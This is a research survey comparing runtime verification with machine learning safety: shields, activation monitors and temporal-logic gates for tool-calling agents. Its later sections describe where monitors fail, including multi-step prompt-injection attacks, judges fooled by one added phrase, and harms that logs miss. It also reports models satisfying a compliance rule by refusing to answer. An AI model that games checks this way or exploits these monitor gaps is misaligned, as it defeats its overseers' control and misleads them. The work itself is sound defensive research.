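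Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if combining them reveals something that neither shows alone. They call the pair noninteractive if neither cites the other and other papers seldom or never cite them together. Useful connections can go unnoticed even between literatures that do interact, as in two of their seven examples, both about Alzheimer's disease.

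The same reasoning gives a test for a missed transfer between runtime verification and machine learning safety research. Four conditions have to hold:

1. Researchers in one field published a result.
2. Researchers in the other field later worked on the same problem.
3. The later work doesn't use the result.
4. Using it would plausibly have helped.

The fourth condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that didn't happen. A trial tested Swanson's hypothesis, but the nearest equivalent here is a case where someone eventually borrows the idea and it works.

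### Shields for learning agents

In 2015, formal methods researchers proposed attaching a "shield" to a system to enforce safety properties while it ran. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and so has to try bad actions to discover that they are bad. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), they described the two fields' views of safety as complementary but "mostly isolated".

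One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay as it is for at least three seconds after each change. The researchers build the shield as follows:

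1. Translate the rules into an automaton.
2. Write a second automaton that describes how the water can behave. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The description needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that could happen.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each turn the environment picks a water level that the second automaton allows, and the agent then picks a valve setting. The agent loses if it breaks a rule.
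4. Find the set W of states from which the agent can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does.
5. While the agent runs, allow exactly those actions that keep it in W.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. Starting from 94 litres, the level could therefore reach 100, which breaks the rule. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

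Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks a rule as long as its surroundings behave as described, and that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under that description. These two results closely resemble soundness and transparency in enforcement theory. If the water does something the second automaton excludes, this counts as a win for the agent in the game, so the guarantee no longer applies.

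The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. If the shield replaces the action, designers can either penalise the agent for its unsafe choice or give it the reward that the substitute action earned. An agent that gets the substitute's reward has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe action, so removing the shield after training would be dangerous. Penalties discourage the unsafe action but don't guarantee that the agent will stop choosing it.

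In a simulation of a car driving round a block, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent scored about as well as it did without the shield. The simulators gave the shields exact positions and oxygen levels, which a real car or submarine would have to estimate.

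The paper appeared at AAAI, a general AI conference, in February 2018. Later researchers worked on its two main practical problems: the size of the computation and the need for a model of the surroundings. Könighofer and colleagues explain that analysing every state in advance becomes intractable in large environments. They describe analysing only the next few steps instead, in the time between the agent's decisions. This analysis can take arbitrarily long, so it suits agents that can safely wait.

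Recent shields learn their model of the environment from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield with the agent's own experience. This creates a conflict, because the agent may have to try forbidden actions to learn whether they are safe. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) addresses the danger that a shield looks safe only on the data used to build it. The method uses one batch of data to propose a larger safe set and a separate batch to try to certify it. The agent gets the larger set only if certification succeeds.

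Shields have also become easier to use. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) wraps an ordinary training environment and removes unsafe actions from the agent's options at every step. In one demonstration, the agent crosses a slippery grid beside lava. The tool computes the risk of each action in each state, and the user sets a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001, that determines how far from the lava the agent must stay.

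Shielding transferred to reinforcement learning. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites about a dozen papers on shields alongside standard machine learning work on robots and Atari games. Formal methods researchers had also read some safety research, since *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) cites the 2016 agenda on accidents in machine learning. But none of the four safety papers from 2021 and 2025 discussed above cites any work on shields. The idea reached reinforcement learning researchers well before it reached people who monitor language models.

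### Remembering what a network did in training

Nobody can write a formal specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so a monitor for an image classifier has no rule to check against. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, describe the solution as a move from checking behaviour to checking data. The monitor compares the network's current internal activity with its activity during training.

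Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built an early monitor of this kind. Many networks use neurons that output either zero or a positive number, so each neuron is either off or on. After training, the researchers ran the training images through the network again and stored, for each class, the on-off patterns that correctly classified images produced in a late layer. They then added all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons. For example, if the only stored pattern is 001 and γ is 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. It flags an image if its pattern is not in the set for the class the network chose.

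The researchers stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, which the tool DejaVu also uses for sets of recipients. Looking up a pattern therefore takes time proportional to the number of neurons, regardless of how many patterns the diagram contains. The table shows their results on handwritten digits. The last column follows from the network's overall error rate of 1.19%.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network got wrong | Share of all errors caught |
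|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Cheng and his co-authors emphasise that every alarm is genuine, meaning that the pattern is outside the stored set. They contrast this with statistical detectors, which can offer only probable guarantees, and expect it to make the monitor easier to certify. But the network can still classify an input correctly when its pattern is new. With γ at 2, it had classified about two thirds of the flagged digits correctly, and 84% of its errors produced no alarm.

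A box monitor, which is simpler still, records the lowest and highest value of each neuron during training and flags any input that produces a value outside those ranges. Wu and colleagues give an example with two neurons and five data points. In three, the first neuron is low (0.1 to 0.2) and the second is higher (0.5 to 1.0). In the other two, the first is high (0.6 to 1.0) and the second is low (0.2 to 0.3). A single box around all five points spans 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. A new input with the values (0.8, 0.9) falls inside it, although no training point was high on both neurons. If the designer first groups the points into these two clusters and draws a box around each, the new input falls outside both.

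Engineers can also try to prove that no values inside a box make the network's remaining layers produce a dangerous output. This is much easier than a proof about every possible image, because it leaves out the image and the earlier layers. The monitor then checks during operation that the values are inside the box.

Machine learning researchers were using statistics to work on much the same problem. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, a tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), presents both families of methods together. The table compares four of those methods with a probe, a small classifier that developers now train on a language model's activations.

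| Method | Origin | What the designer takes from training data | When the monitor flags an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | machine learning | the trained network itself | the probability is low |
| Mahalanobis distance | machine learning | the mean and correlations of the neurons' values | the values are far from the mean, allowing for correlations |
| On-off patterns | formal methods | the set of patterns | no stored pattern is close enough |
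| Boxes | formal methods | each neuron's lowest and highest value | any value is out of range |
| Probe | machine learning | weights learned from labelled examples | the score for harm is high |

The formal methods enclose everything the network did on the recorded data and assume nothing about how the values are distributed. Statistical methods often do make such assumptions. For example, the common rule that 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean holds only for a bell curve. The tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite spread but guarantees only that at least 1 − 1/3², or about 89%, of values lie within that range. To guarantee 99.7%, a designer would need to allow about 18 standard deviations on either side, and a monitor that tolerant would probably miss most unfamiliar inputs.

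Formal methods researchers were the first to miss relevant work from the other field. The 2018 paper on activation patterns has twelve references, and none is about detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel had published their softmax detector two years earlier and tested it on the same two problems, errors and unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* had improved on that detector in 2017. Cheng and his co-authors could have used either as an easy baseline. Without one, readers can't tell from their results whether storing patterns works better than checking the network's own confidence. The omission didn't last, since the 2023 tutorial begins with the machine learning methods.

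The formal idea then crossed in the other direction. In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) discuss earlier safety monitors based on boxes, ranges and on-off patterns, and object that the existing pattern monitor was "unscalable to any modern DNN architecture". Its designers had themselves put the practical limit of its decision diagrams at around 200 neurons, and in larger layers they monitored only the most important ones. Olber and colleagues replaced the diagrams with a plain list and compared each new pattern with the whole list in parallel on a graphics processor. They also extracted short patterns from the convolutional layers common in image networks by keeping only the strongest response in each channel.

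Their detector outperformed the leading methods in tests on seven image datasets. This result is the closest parallel here to the Raynaud's trial, because it suggests that on-off patterns had been worth borrowing all along. But part of the gain came from the new way of extracting the patterns, so copying the 2018 monitor directly might have helped much less.

Later machine learning work didn't always build on this line. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) score an input by how often the training data put each neuron into a similar state. They took the idea from software testing, where engineers suspect bugs in code that tests rarely run. They cite neither the 2018 monitor nor Olber and colleagues' detector, so a similar idea reached them through software engineering instead. They probably lost nothing by not building on the earlier work. Their detector beat 21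 earlier methods on three benchmarks, and they argue that on-off thresholds discard useful detail, although they direct this criticism at other papers.

Machine learning researchers also offered an explanation relevant to box monitors. Many networks rescale their neurons' values using averages measured on training data. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) shows that this can produce abnormally high values when the images are unfamiliar. When the researchers used averages measured on the unfamiliar images instead, the values looked normal. A box monitor may therefore work partly because of how a particular network rescales its values. A designer would want to know this before moving the monitor to another network.

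Probes on language models fail the second condition of the test because they are built to detect harm, while pattern monitors detect novelty, which is a weak sign of harm in a language model. Researchers who built probes without using pattern monitors therefore didn't miss a solution to their problem. The two fields did share the problem of detecting unfamiliar images, and there the transfer was partial and took about four years.

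### Estimating bias in a running system

Fairness monitoring is harder to classify. Runtime verification researchers have designed monitors that estimate a deployed system's bias from its decisions, and a common measure is the gap between two groups' chances of getting a loan. Suppose a bank has decided 1,000 applications from each group and approved 60% in one and 48% in the other. Some of the 12-point gap may be luck. If each group's applicants have a fixed, independent chance of approval, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts both true rates within ε of the observed ones, with probability at least 1 − α, where

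ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

and n is the number of decisions per group. With α at 5%, ε is 4.7 percentage points, so the true gap lies between about 3 and 21 points.

This calculation is valid for one planned check. An auditor who checks after every pair of decisions needs intervals that hold at every check, like those in *Alignment Monitoring*. A crude way to get them is to divide the permitted error α among the checks, giving the nth check α / (n(n + 1)). After 1,000 decisions per group, the margin on the gap is then 19 points instead of 9, so the data no longer rule out equal treatment. After 10,000 per group, the margin is about 7 points, so a gap that was still 12 points would justify an alarm.

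The monitor also depends on what the bank can record. The bank can measure an approval gap from just each applicant's group and the decision. Another standard of fairness is that people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in both groups. The bank can't check this directly, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The fairness papers at the runtime verification conference and Alamdari and colleagues' presentation at a fairness conference are evidence of contact between runtime verification and fairness research, but they don't show that the audiences went on to use the methods. So fairness monitoring is at most a partial transfer. It isn't a missed transfer for machine learning safety researchers, because few of them were working on biased decisions. They do face a similar statistical problem when they track a deployed classifier's false-alarm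 rate day after day. But the intervals used to estimate such rates come from statistics, so safety researchers could learn about them without reading runtime verification papers.

### When ignoring a method was reasonable

In some of these cases, researchers arguably had good reasons not to adopt the other field's methods. Pattern monitors would scale badly to language models. A model trained on ten trillion tokens would produce ten trillion patterns, which would fill more than a petabyte at 1,000 bits each. A developer could store only a sample, but then many harmless inputs would look new. Shields need a description of everything the environment might do, and nobody has one for the people who read an assistant's emails.

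The reply is weaker when the obstacle was fixable. The 200-neuron limit was a good reason not to use decision diagrams on large networks, but Olber and colleagues showed that it wasn't a reason to abandon on-off patterns.

The reply also doesn't cover the simplest kind of enforcement. A monitor for policy A, which forbids transfers after the user has revoked access, needs one bit of memory, no model of the user and no record of the training data. Scale and false assumptions can explain why researchers who monitor language models didn't use shields and pattern monitors, but not why they neglected such a simple method once those models began to call tools.

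## What does runtime verification offer agent safety?

Since 2025, researchers have tested formal monitors on tool-calling agents. The monitors have worked best for rules about the order of logged events. They have worked much less well when the log omits relevant events or the rule depends on what a message means. Even when a monitor correctly blocks an action, the agent may not go on to finish its task safely.

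### Harm spread over several steps

An attacker can lead an agent to a harmful result through tool calls that each look ordinary. STAC, a benchmark of 483 recorded attacks of this kind, reports that more than 90% of them succeed. A guardrail that inspects one call at a time will miss many of these attacks. A developer could instead have a language model read the whole trace or a formal monitor track it.

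Alamdari and colleagues compared these options. In text-based simulations, language-model agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal and carried out a simple science experiment. The agents had to obey rules about order, such as delivering one package before another, and sometimes broke them. Over 40 runs, the researchers tested four ways of finding the violations:

- a judge that read the log and the rules in English
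- a judge that also received examples of compliance and violation
- a judge that received the examples and a correct list of the predicates true at every step
- a language model that only labelled the predicates, while a temporal-logic monitor checked their order

Labelling plus monitoring did best in all three simulations, even with small labelling models. Giving the judges correct labels didn't reliably help them, so they seem to have trouble reasoning about the order of events over time, not just recognising events.

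The researchers used the same monitor, given perfect labels, as ground truth, so the combined method could fail only if a label was wrong. That is fair for rules with an exact meaning, but the experiment couldn't show whether a formal rule captured what its author wanted.

Their monitor uses progression, which rewrites the rule after every event into the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Policy A, which forbids transfers after the user revokes access, starts as □(revoke → □ ¬transfer). After a revocation it becomes □ ¬transfer, and if a transfer follows, it becomes "false". An engineer can read the current formula at any point, or add a plain-English version to the agent's prompt as a reminder.

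To see where judges fail, Alamdari and colleagues generated random sequences of events and asked models whether event B had occurred at any point after event A. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the two events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell to nearly chance over longer gaps. Frontier models handled this rule well, but their accuracy declined in the same way on a more complicated one. Stronger models have appeared since, so judges can probably handle longer gaps now. A formal monitor with correct labels doesn't make these mistakes at any distance.

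The same researchers also tried to prevent violations. Their system sampled possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation in the next three steps. If the risk was too high, it chose among new samples, added a reminder to the prompt, or switched to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of these responses reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. However, a developer would have to find out which response works for a particular agent.

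*AgentLTL* reports that most models chose suitable tools but called them in the wrong order. Its benchmark has twelve workflow patterns, including loops and branches, that take between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic, so a wrong answer mostly reflects a failure to follow the procedure. Each run's compliance is scored as 1 minus the weighted share of rules it broke. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order, so grading its final answers alone would have missed most of its violations.

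The same rules can also block calls. In the table, "warn" means the system blocks a forbidden call but allows it if the agent repeats it, and "stop" means repeated violations of one rule end the run.

| Model | No blocking | Warn | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
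| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings raised the scores of five of the seven models. Stopping the agent gave three models their lowest scores, probably in part because an unfinished run also breaks rules about steps the agent never reached. Warnings produced the best scores, but an agent can override them, so they wouldn't be strict enough for policy A.

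The compliance score also worked as a training signal. After training with a reward that included it, a small model, Qwen3-4B, correctly answered 46% of tasks with unfamiliar patterns, up from 8%, and its compliance on them rose from 0.63 to 0.80, though there were only 39 such tasks. A separate experiment revealed a flaw in one compliance rule, which required every name and number in an answer to appear in some tool result. When the researchers told larger models to answer only from retrieved evidence, compliance rose, but mostly because the models refused to answer. A refusal contains no names or numbers, so it automatically satisfies the rule.

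### Blocking before an irreversible act

Nobody can recall a sent email, so a monitor has to check it beforehand. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, does this while the language model is still producing the tool call. In one example, a customer-service agent may look up an order only after it has identified the user, and only if the order belongs to that user. Agent-C enforces the rule as follows:

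1. It translates the rules and the trace so far into logical formulas.
2. The language model generates a tool name and its arguments.
3. Agent-C looks up any facts the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
4. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks whether the trace with the new call could still satisfy the rules.
5. If it could, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

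When developers can access the model's token probabilities, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the generated text and make the rejected call less likely. Commercial providers usually don't expose those probabilities, so for their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt, which uses more tokens.

The test in step 4 matches the three-valued verdict of runtime verification because Agent-C rejects a call only when no continuation could comply. So a rule that every opened file must later be closed never blocks opening a file. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, the run ends in an error state. The guarantee of full compliance covers only runs that end normally.

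Tests of Agent-C used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both 2025 models. Open-weight models averaged 38% compliance without a guardrail, 74% with a language-model guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

The theorem predicts a score of 100% if the software works, so the effect on useful work is more informative. The share of tasks that agents completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. On retail tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B, it rose from 26% to 53%, compared with 37% under AgentSpec and 10% under the language-model guard. This measure doesn't count tasks finished by breaking a rule, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the agents could already finish that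 way. Even so, the results show that strict enforcement doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

Ray asks which policies a gate of this kind could enforce. The gate decides on each action before it happens and can't undo an action it has allowed. It must be sound, and it must let every action of a compliant trace through at once and unchanged. Ray proves that such a gate, if it also receives the true value of every predicate, can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to distinguish acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. Policy A and a daily limit on transfers to each recipient both qualify.

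A gate that can only allow or block actions can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows a payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it also prevents the trace "pay, confirm", which complies with the rule. An edit automaton could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives, but not if the confirmation has to come from the receiving bank, which can't confirm a payment it hasn't received.

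A designer could settle for a weaker rule, such as "no new payment until the last one has a confirmation". This is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it, but the final payment may still go unconfirmed. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) instead presents a monitor, ContrAgent, that lists the outstanding duties when a session is about to end and prompts the agent to carry them out. ContrAgent records a violation if the agent doesn't.

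A typing error could make a new rule useless, so its author would like to know whether it can ever block anything. Ray also warns designers of rule languages that no program can answer this question for every rule if the language allows two counters that can go down as well as up. Ray describes a restricted language for which a program can answer it. This language still covers the most obvious rules for an assistant, including spending limits and policy A.

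### Agents that work in parallel

Suppose one agent reads the user's mail and another makes the payments. The user emails a revocation, and the mail agent passes it on, but the payment agent makes a transfer before it receives the message. A log that merges both agents' events by time shows a violation of policy A, although the payment agent could not have prevented it.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) addresses this problem with an example from software development. One agent tests a patch, another looks for security flaws, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge the patch. The tests pass and the Committer receives the result. A later test fails, but the report is still in transit when the Committer decides. A monitor that reads a single log ordered by send time would block the merge because of a report the Committer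 hasn't received.

In Causal Past Logic, a rule refers only to events that could have influenced the decision through a chain of messages. Part of the Committer's rule is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

where S again means "since". The symbol @TestRunner moves the check to the latest event of the testing agent that the Committer could know about. At that event, the tests must have passed at some point, with no failure or new round of testing since. Another part of the rule requires the result to concern the version of the patch that the Committer is about to merge, so an old pass can't justify merging a changed patch.

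To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts the events it knows about for every agent. It attaches these counts and the latest relevant values to its messages. When a message arrives, the recipient keeps the newer information for each agent, so a delayed message can't overwrite a later result. Bollig proves that each agent's monitor computes the formula's correct value, and a computer has checked the proof.

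In the example, this monitor permits the merge even though a test has already failed. That is a fair judgement of the Committer's conduct, but it doesn't show that the patch is safe to merge. A designer may do better to make the Committer request a fresh test result before an irreversible act.

Agents that share a database face a similar problem, because a record can change between the check and the action. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process makes such changes. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another process does, using sixteen operations such as deleting a file or granting someone access. When the software checked a record and wrote to it in separate steps, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, because the researchers forced changes between the two.

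Checking at the moment of writing prevented every unsafe write that the rules covered, but how much harmless work was blocked depended on the type of check. One type, used in some databases, rejects a write if the record's version number has changed. It blocked 80% of actions in 1,600 cases where the change was harmless or irrelevant, such as an update to an audit note. Checking the actual safety conditions, such as whether the approval still stands, blocked none of them. However, this check missed all five of the tested hazards that the stated conditions didn't mention.

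### When a predicate needs a judge

Policy B, which forbids sending personal data to an unapproved recipient, depends on a judge that can be wrong. Ray shows that the information the judge receives determines the lowest possible false-alarm rate for each miss rate. Combining judges or adding another layer of software cannot lower that limit if the information stays the same. Once the judge is making the best use of its information, a developer can reduce both kinds of error only by supplying better information.

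Small errors also add up over a long task. Suppose the agent takes H steps, each step is a violation with probability q, and the judge misses a share β of violations. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is

1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ

If an agent takes 50 steps and violations occur in 1% of steps, a monitor that misses 17% of violations, the rate measured for Anthropic's coding classifier, has about an 8% chance of missing at least one. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a miss rate of about 2%.

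Ray also describes a way to use a limited number of examples to choose a threshold for the judge that guarantees an upper limit on risk, but the guarantee can be useless in practice. He had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were attackers' goals. With the limit at 5%, the method made every judge block everything. The small sample probably explains this. Half of 35 is only 17 or 18 examples, and the standard version of the method adds one miss to those observed, which alone puts the rate above 5%. With the limit at 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

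The guarantee also assumes that later cases resemble the examples, which an attacker can prevent. When Ray added one fixed phrase to the text that the judges read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A monitor for policy A that receives revocations and transfers from the log doesn't have this weakness, because adding a persuasive phrase can't change its verdict.

### What the agent does after a block

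A blocked agent usually tries something else. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one system stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation. A developer can't see this difference in recordings made without the gate, and so has to run the agent with the gate in place.

For an agent whose responses are known, Ray derives when a gate should block an action:

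λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Here p is the probability that the action is a violation, λ is the loss from letting a violation through, and w is the loss from blocking a harmless action. Γ is how much worse the rest of the task is expected to go if the gate blocks the action than if it allows it. If λ is 10, w is 1 and p is 0.2, the left side is 1.2. If the agent responds to a block by asking the user for help, Γ is probably small and the gate should block. If the agent tends to look for a more dangerous route, Γ may be above 1.2, in which case the gate should allow the action.

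Ray then ran a small agent on AgentDojo 949 times under each condition. A strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it intervened on 78% of tool calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate intervened on 12% of calls, and 30 attacks still succeeded, which was not a statistically clear improvement. When Ray compared 389 matched tasks with and without the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Random variation between runs could account for some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate.

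*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that blocking is not enough. The study ran two open models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, on τ-bench for 2,970 episodes. In some versions, the same language model also acted as a verifier, which could reject an action and explain why. The reported interception rate was as high as 94%, yet fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and successfully in most settings. Recovery after a block ranged from almost zero to 21%, and runs with verification used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

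Without the verifier, the agents had completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks within the rules, so verification mostly failed to produce safe work rather than preventing it. The 94% figure is also hard to reconcile with the outcomes. It comes from the larger model on retail tasks, where 21.2% of tasks ended in success with a rule broken without the verifier, and 20.9% did with a verifier that had the full policy. The usual violation there was using an invented user or order number. A formal monitor could catch many of these by requiring that each number appear in an earlier message or tool result. Sah and colleagues recommend such a check but didn't test it.

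ContrAgent produced much better results on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, on 40 tasks in each of seven areas.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Language-model guard | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

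The language-model guard failed because it blocked too much. ContrAgent also tells the agent which step is missing, such as checking the refund policy, which probably helps it recover. When tasks had ten or more rules, agents given the procedure in the prompt completed only 18% of the permitted ones, compared with at least 77% under ContrAgent. But Xiao and colleagues built their rules from the same written procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring. Two of the three authors also belong to Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

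Enforcement therefore doesn't seem to inevitably reduce task completion. Both ContrAgent and Agent-C had exact rules and capable agents, while the agents in *The Verifier Tax* were small and their verifier made mistakes. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm, as *AgentLTL* points out. If an assistant sells shares to pay the rent and is then blocked before paying it, its user is worse off than if it had never started.

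### What the logs leave out

Kekatos and colleagues report the most discouraging results for formal monitoring. Their general approval rules flagged 70.1% of AgentDojo's successful attacks but also 29.3% of its harmless runs. When they replayed STAC's recorded attacks, the same rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). STAC has no harmless runs, so this test couldn't measure false alarms.

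Three separate monitors, including DejaVu and one whose core has a computer-checked proof, flagged the same 347 chains, so they were almost certainly applying the rules correctly. The problem was again the logs, which contained hardly any approvals. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where payments are normal, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, which is too many for a bank to use such a monitor to block payments.

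Timing also limited how much harm the rules could have prevented. A rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of AgentDojo's successful attacks, at that call in another 17.7%, and not at all in the rest.

More specific rules helped. One flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the user's account records:

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p))

Compared with a rule that flagged every transfer, the specific rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but in 700 runs from many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms. It couldn't add any, because it flags only some of the transfers that the broader rule flags. However, the rule is only as reliable as the account records. Text planted by an attacker could defeat a simple version, but accepting payees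 only from lookups the agent itself had made stopped the attacks the researchers tried.

Better software can't recover the missing approvals, because each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, and the user never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where users and agents converse, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain a user's permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't measure how many attacks a monitor would catch. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that future logs record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after. None of the three attack benchmarks they examined records times, so nobody could use them to test a rule such as "only with consent from the last 24 hours".

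Xiao and colleagues' results on AgentDojo show how much performance depends on the information in the rules. Across 22 models, ContrAgent would have reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% while wrongly blocking 0.8% of harmless work. Its rules included the legitimate recipients for each task, which the researchers took partly from the benchmark's own solutions. A real assistant would not have those solutions, but the user's address book and list of approved payees could replace some of that information, so performance in practice probably lies somewhere between the two sets of results. Both studies used recordings, so neither can show what the agents would have done after a block.

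### Harms that no rule over events describes

A gate between the agent and its tools cannot block harm that never passes through a tool call. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed on AgentDojo, 82% involved no malicious call. Some of these only changed the agent's reply to the user.

Other harm depends on meaning. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, Kekatos and colleagues' general rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two. Most of the unsafe records involved harms such as leaked private information or dangerous advice. ContrAgent caught 87% of unsafe records on the same benchmark with few false alarms, using rules derived from the benchmark's own list of risks. Such rules can test for particular words and patterns, so they can detect more harm in text than the general rules' results suggest. It is uncertain how well they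 would work on risks from another list, and the records ContrAgent missed were again those where the harm depended on meaning.

These monitors also can't enforce rules about influence, such as "nothing in this confidential file may affect emails to a competitor". Schneider's argument about information flow still applies to them, and *AgentLTL* lists a similar limit for its own language. A designer can instead use a rule like Schneider's "no Send after FileRead", but that also blocks harmless emails sent after a file is read.

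For policy B, a formal monitor can't decide whether a note about a tenant's dialysis is personal, but it can enforce a rule that no message is sent until the judge has cleared its exact text for that recipient. This rule is a safety property, and each of its predicates corresponds to a log entry. Enforcing it prevents the assistant from skipping the check or changing the message afterwards, so the remaining risk comes from the judge's mistakes.

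## What does machine learning safety research offer runtime verification?

Runtime verification researchers can enforce many rules exactly, if they know which predicates are true. Machine learning safety researchers mostly work on questions that no program answers with certainty, so they have learned to build classifiers that are sometimes wrong and to measure how often.

### Errors add up over a task

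Policy B forbids sending personal data to an unapproved recipient. In first-order temporal logic it is

□ ∀m ∀x (send(m, x) → (approved(x) ∨ ¬personal(m)))

The monitor can check approved(x) against a list and use a language-model judge to evaluate personal(m). Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the assistant sends 50 harmless messages to people who aren't on the list. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

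| False-alarm rate per message | 10 messages | 50 messages | 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 55.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |

Real errors are probably not independent. A judge that wrongly flags one message in a thread may well wrongly flag the next for the same reason, so the false alarms would cluster in fewer tasks. Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 messages can't exceed 50 × 1%, or 50%.

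The harm from a false alarm depends on how the monitor treats blocked actions. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that a monitor which records attempts will correctly report "violated" permanently after the first forbidden attempt, even if the system blocked it. If the system blocks every action while that verdict stands, one false alarm ends the task, and about two in five of the 50-message tasks would end this way. A gate can instead check whether the next action is acceptable given the actions that went through. It would then block only the flagged messages, on average one for every two tasks. Resetting the monitor after each block is unsafe because it could also erase a revocation.

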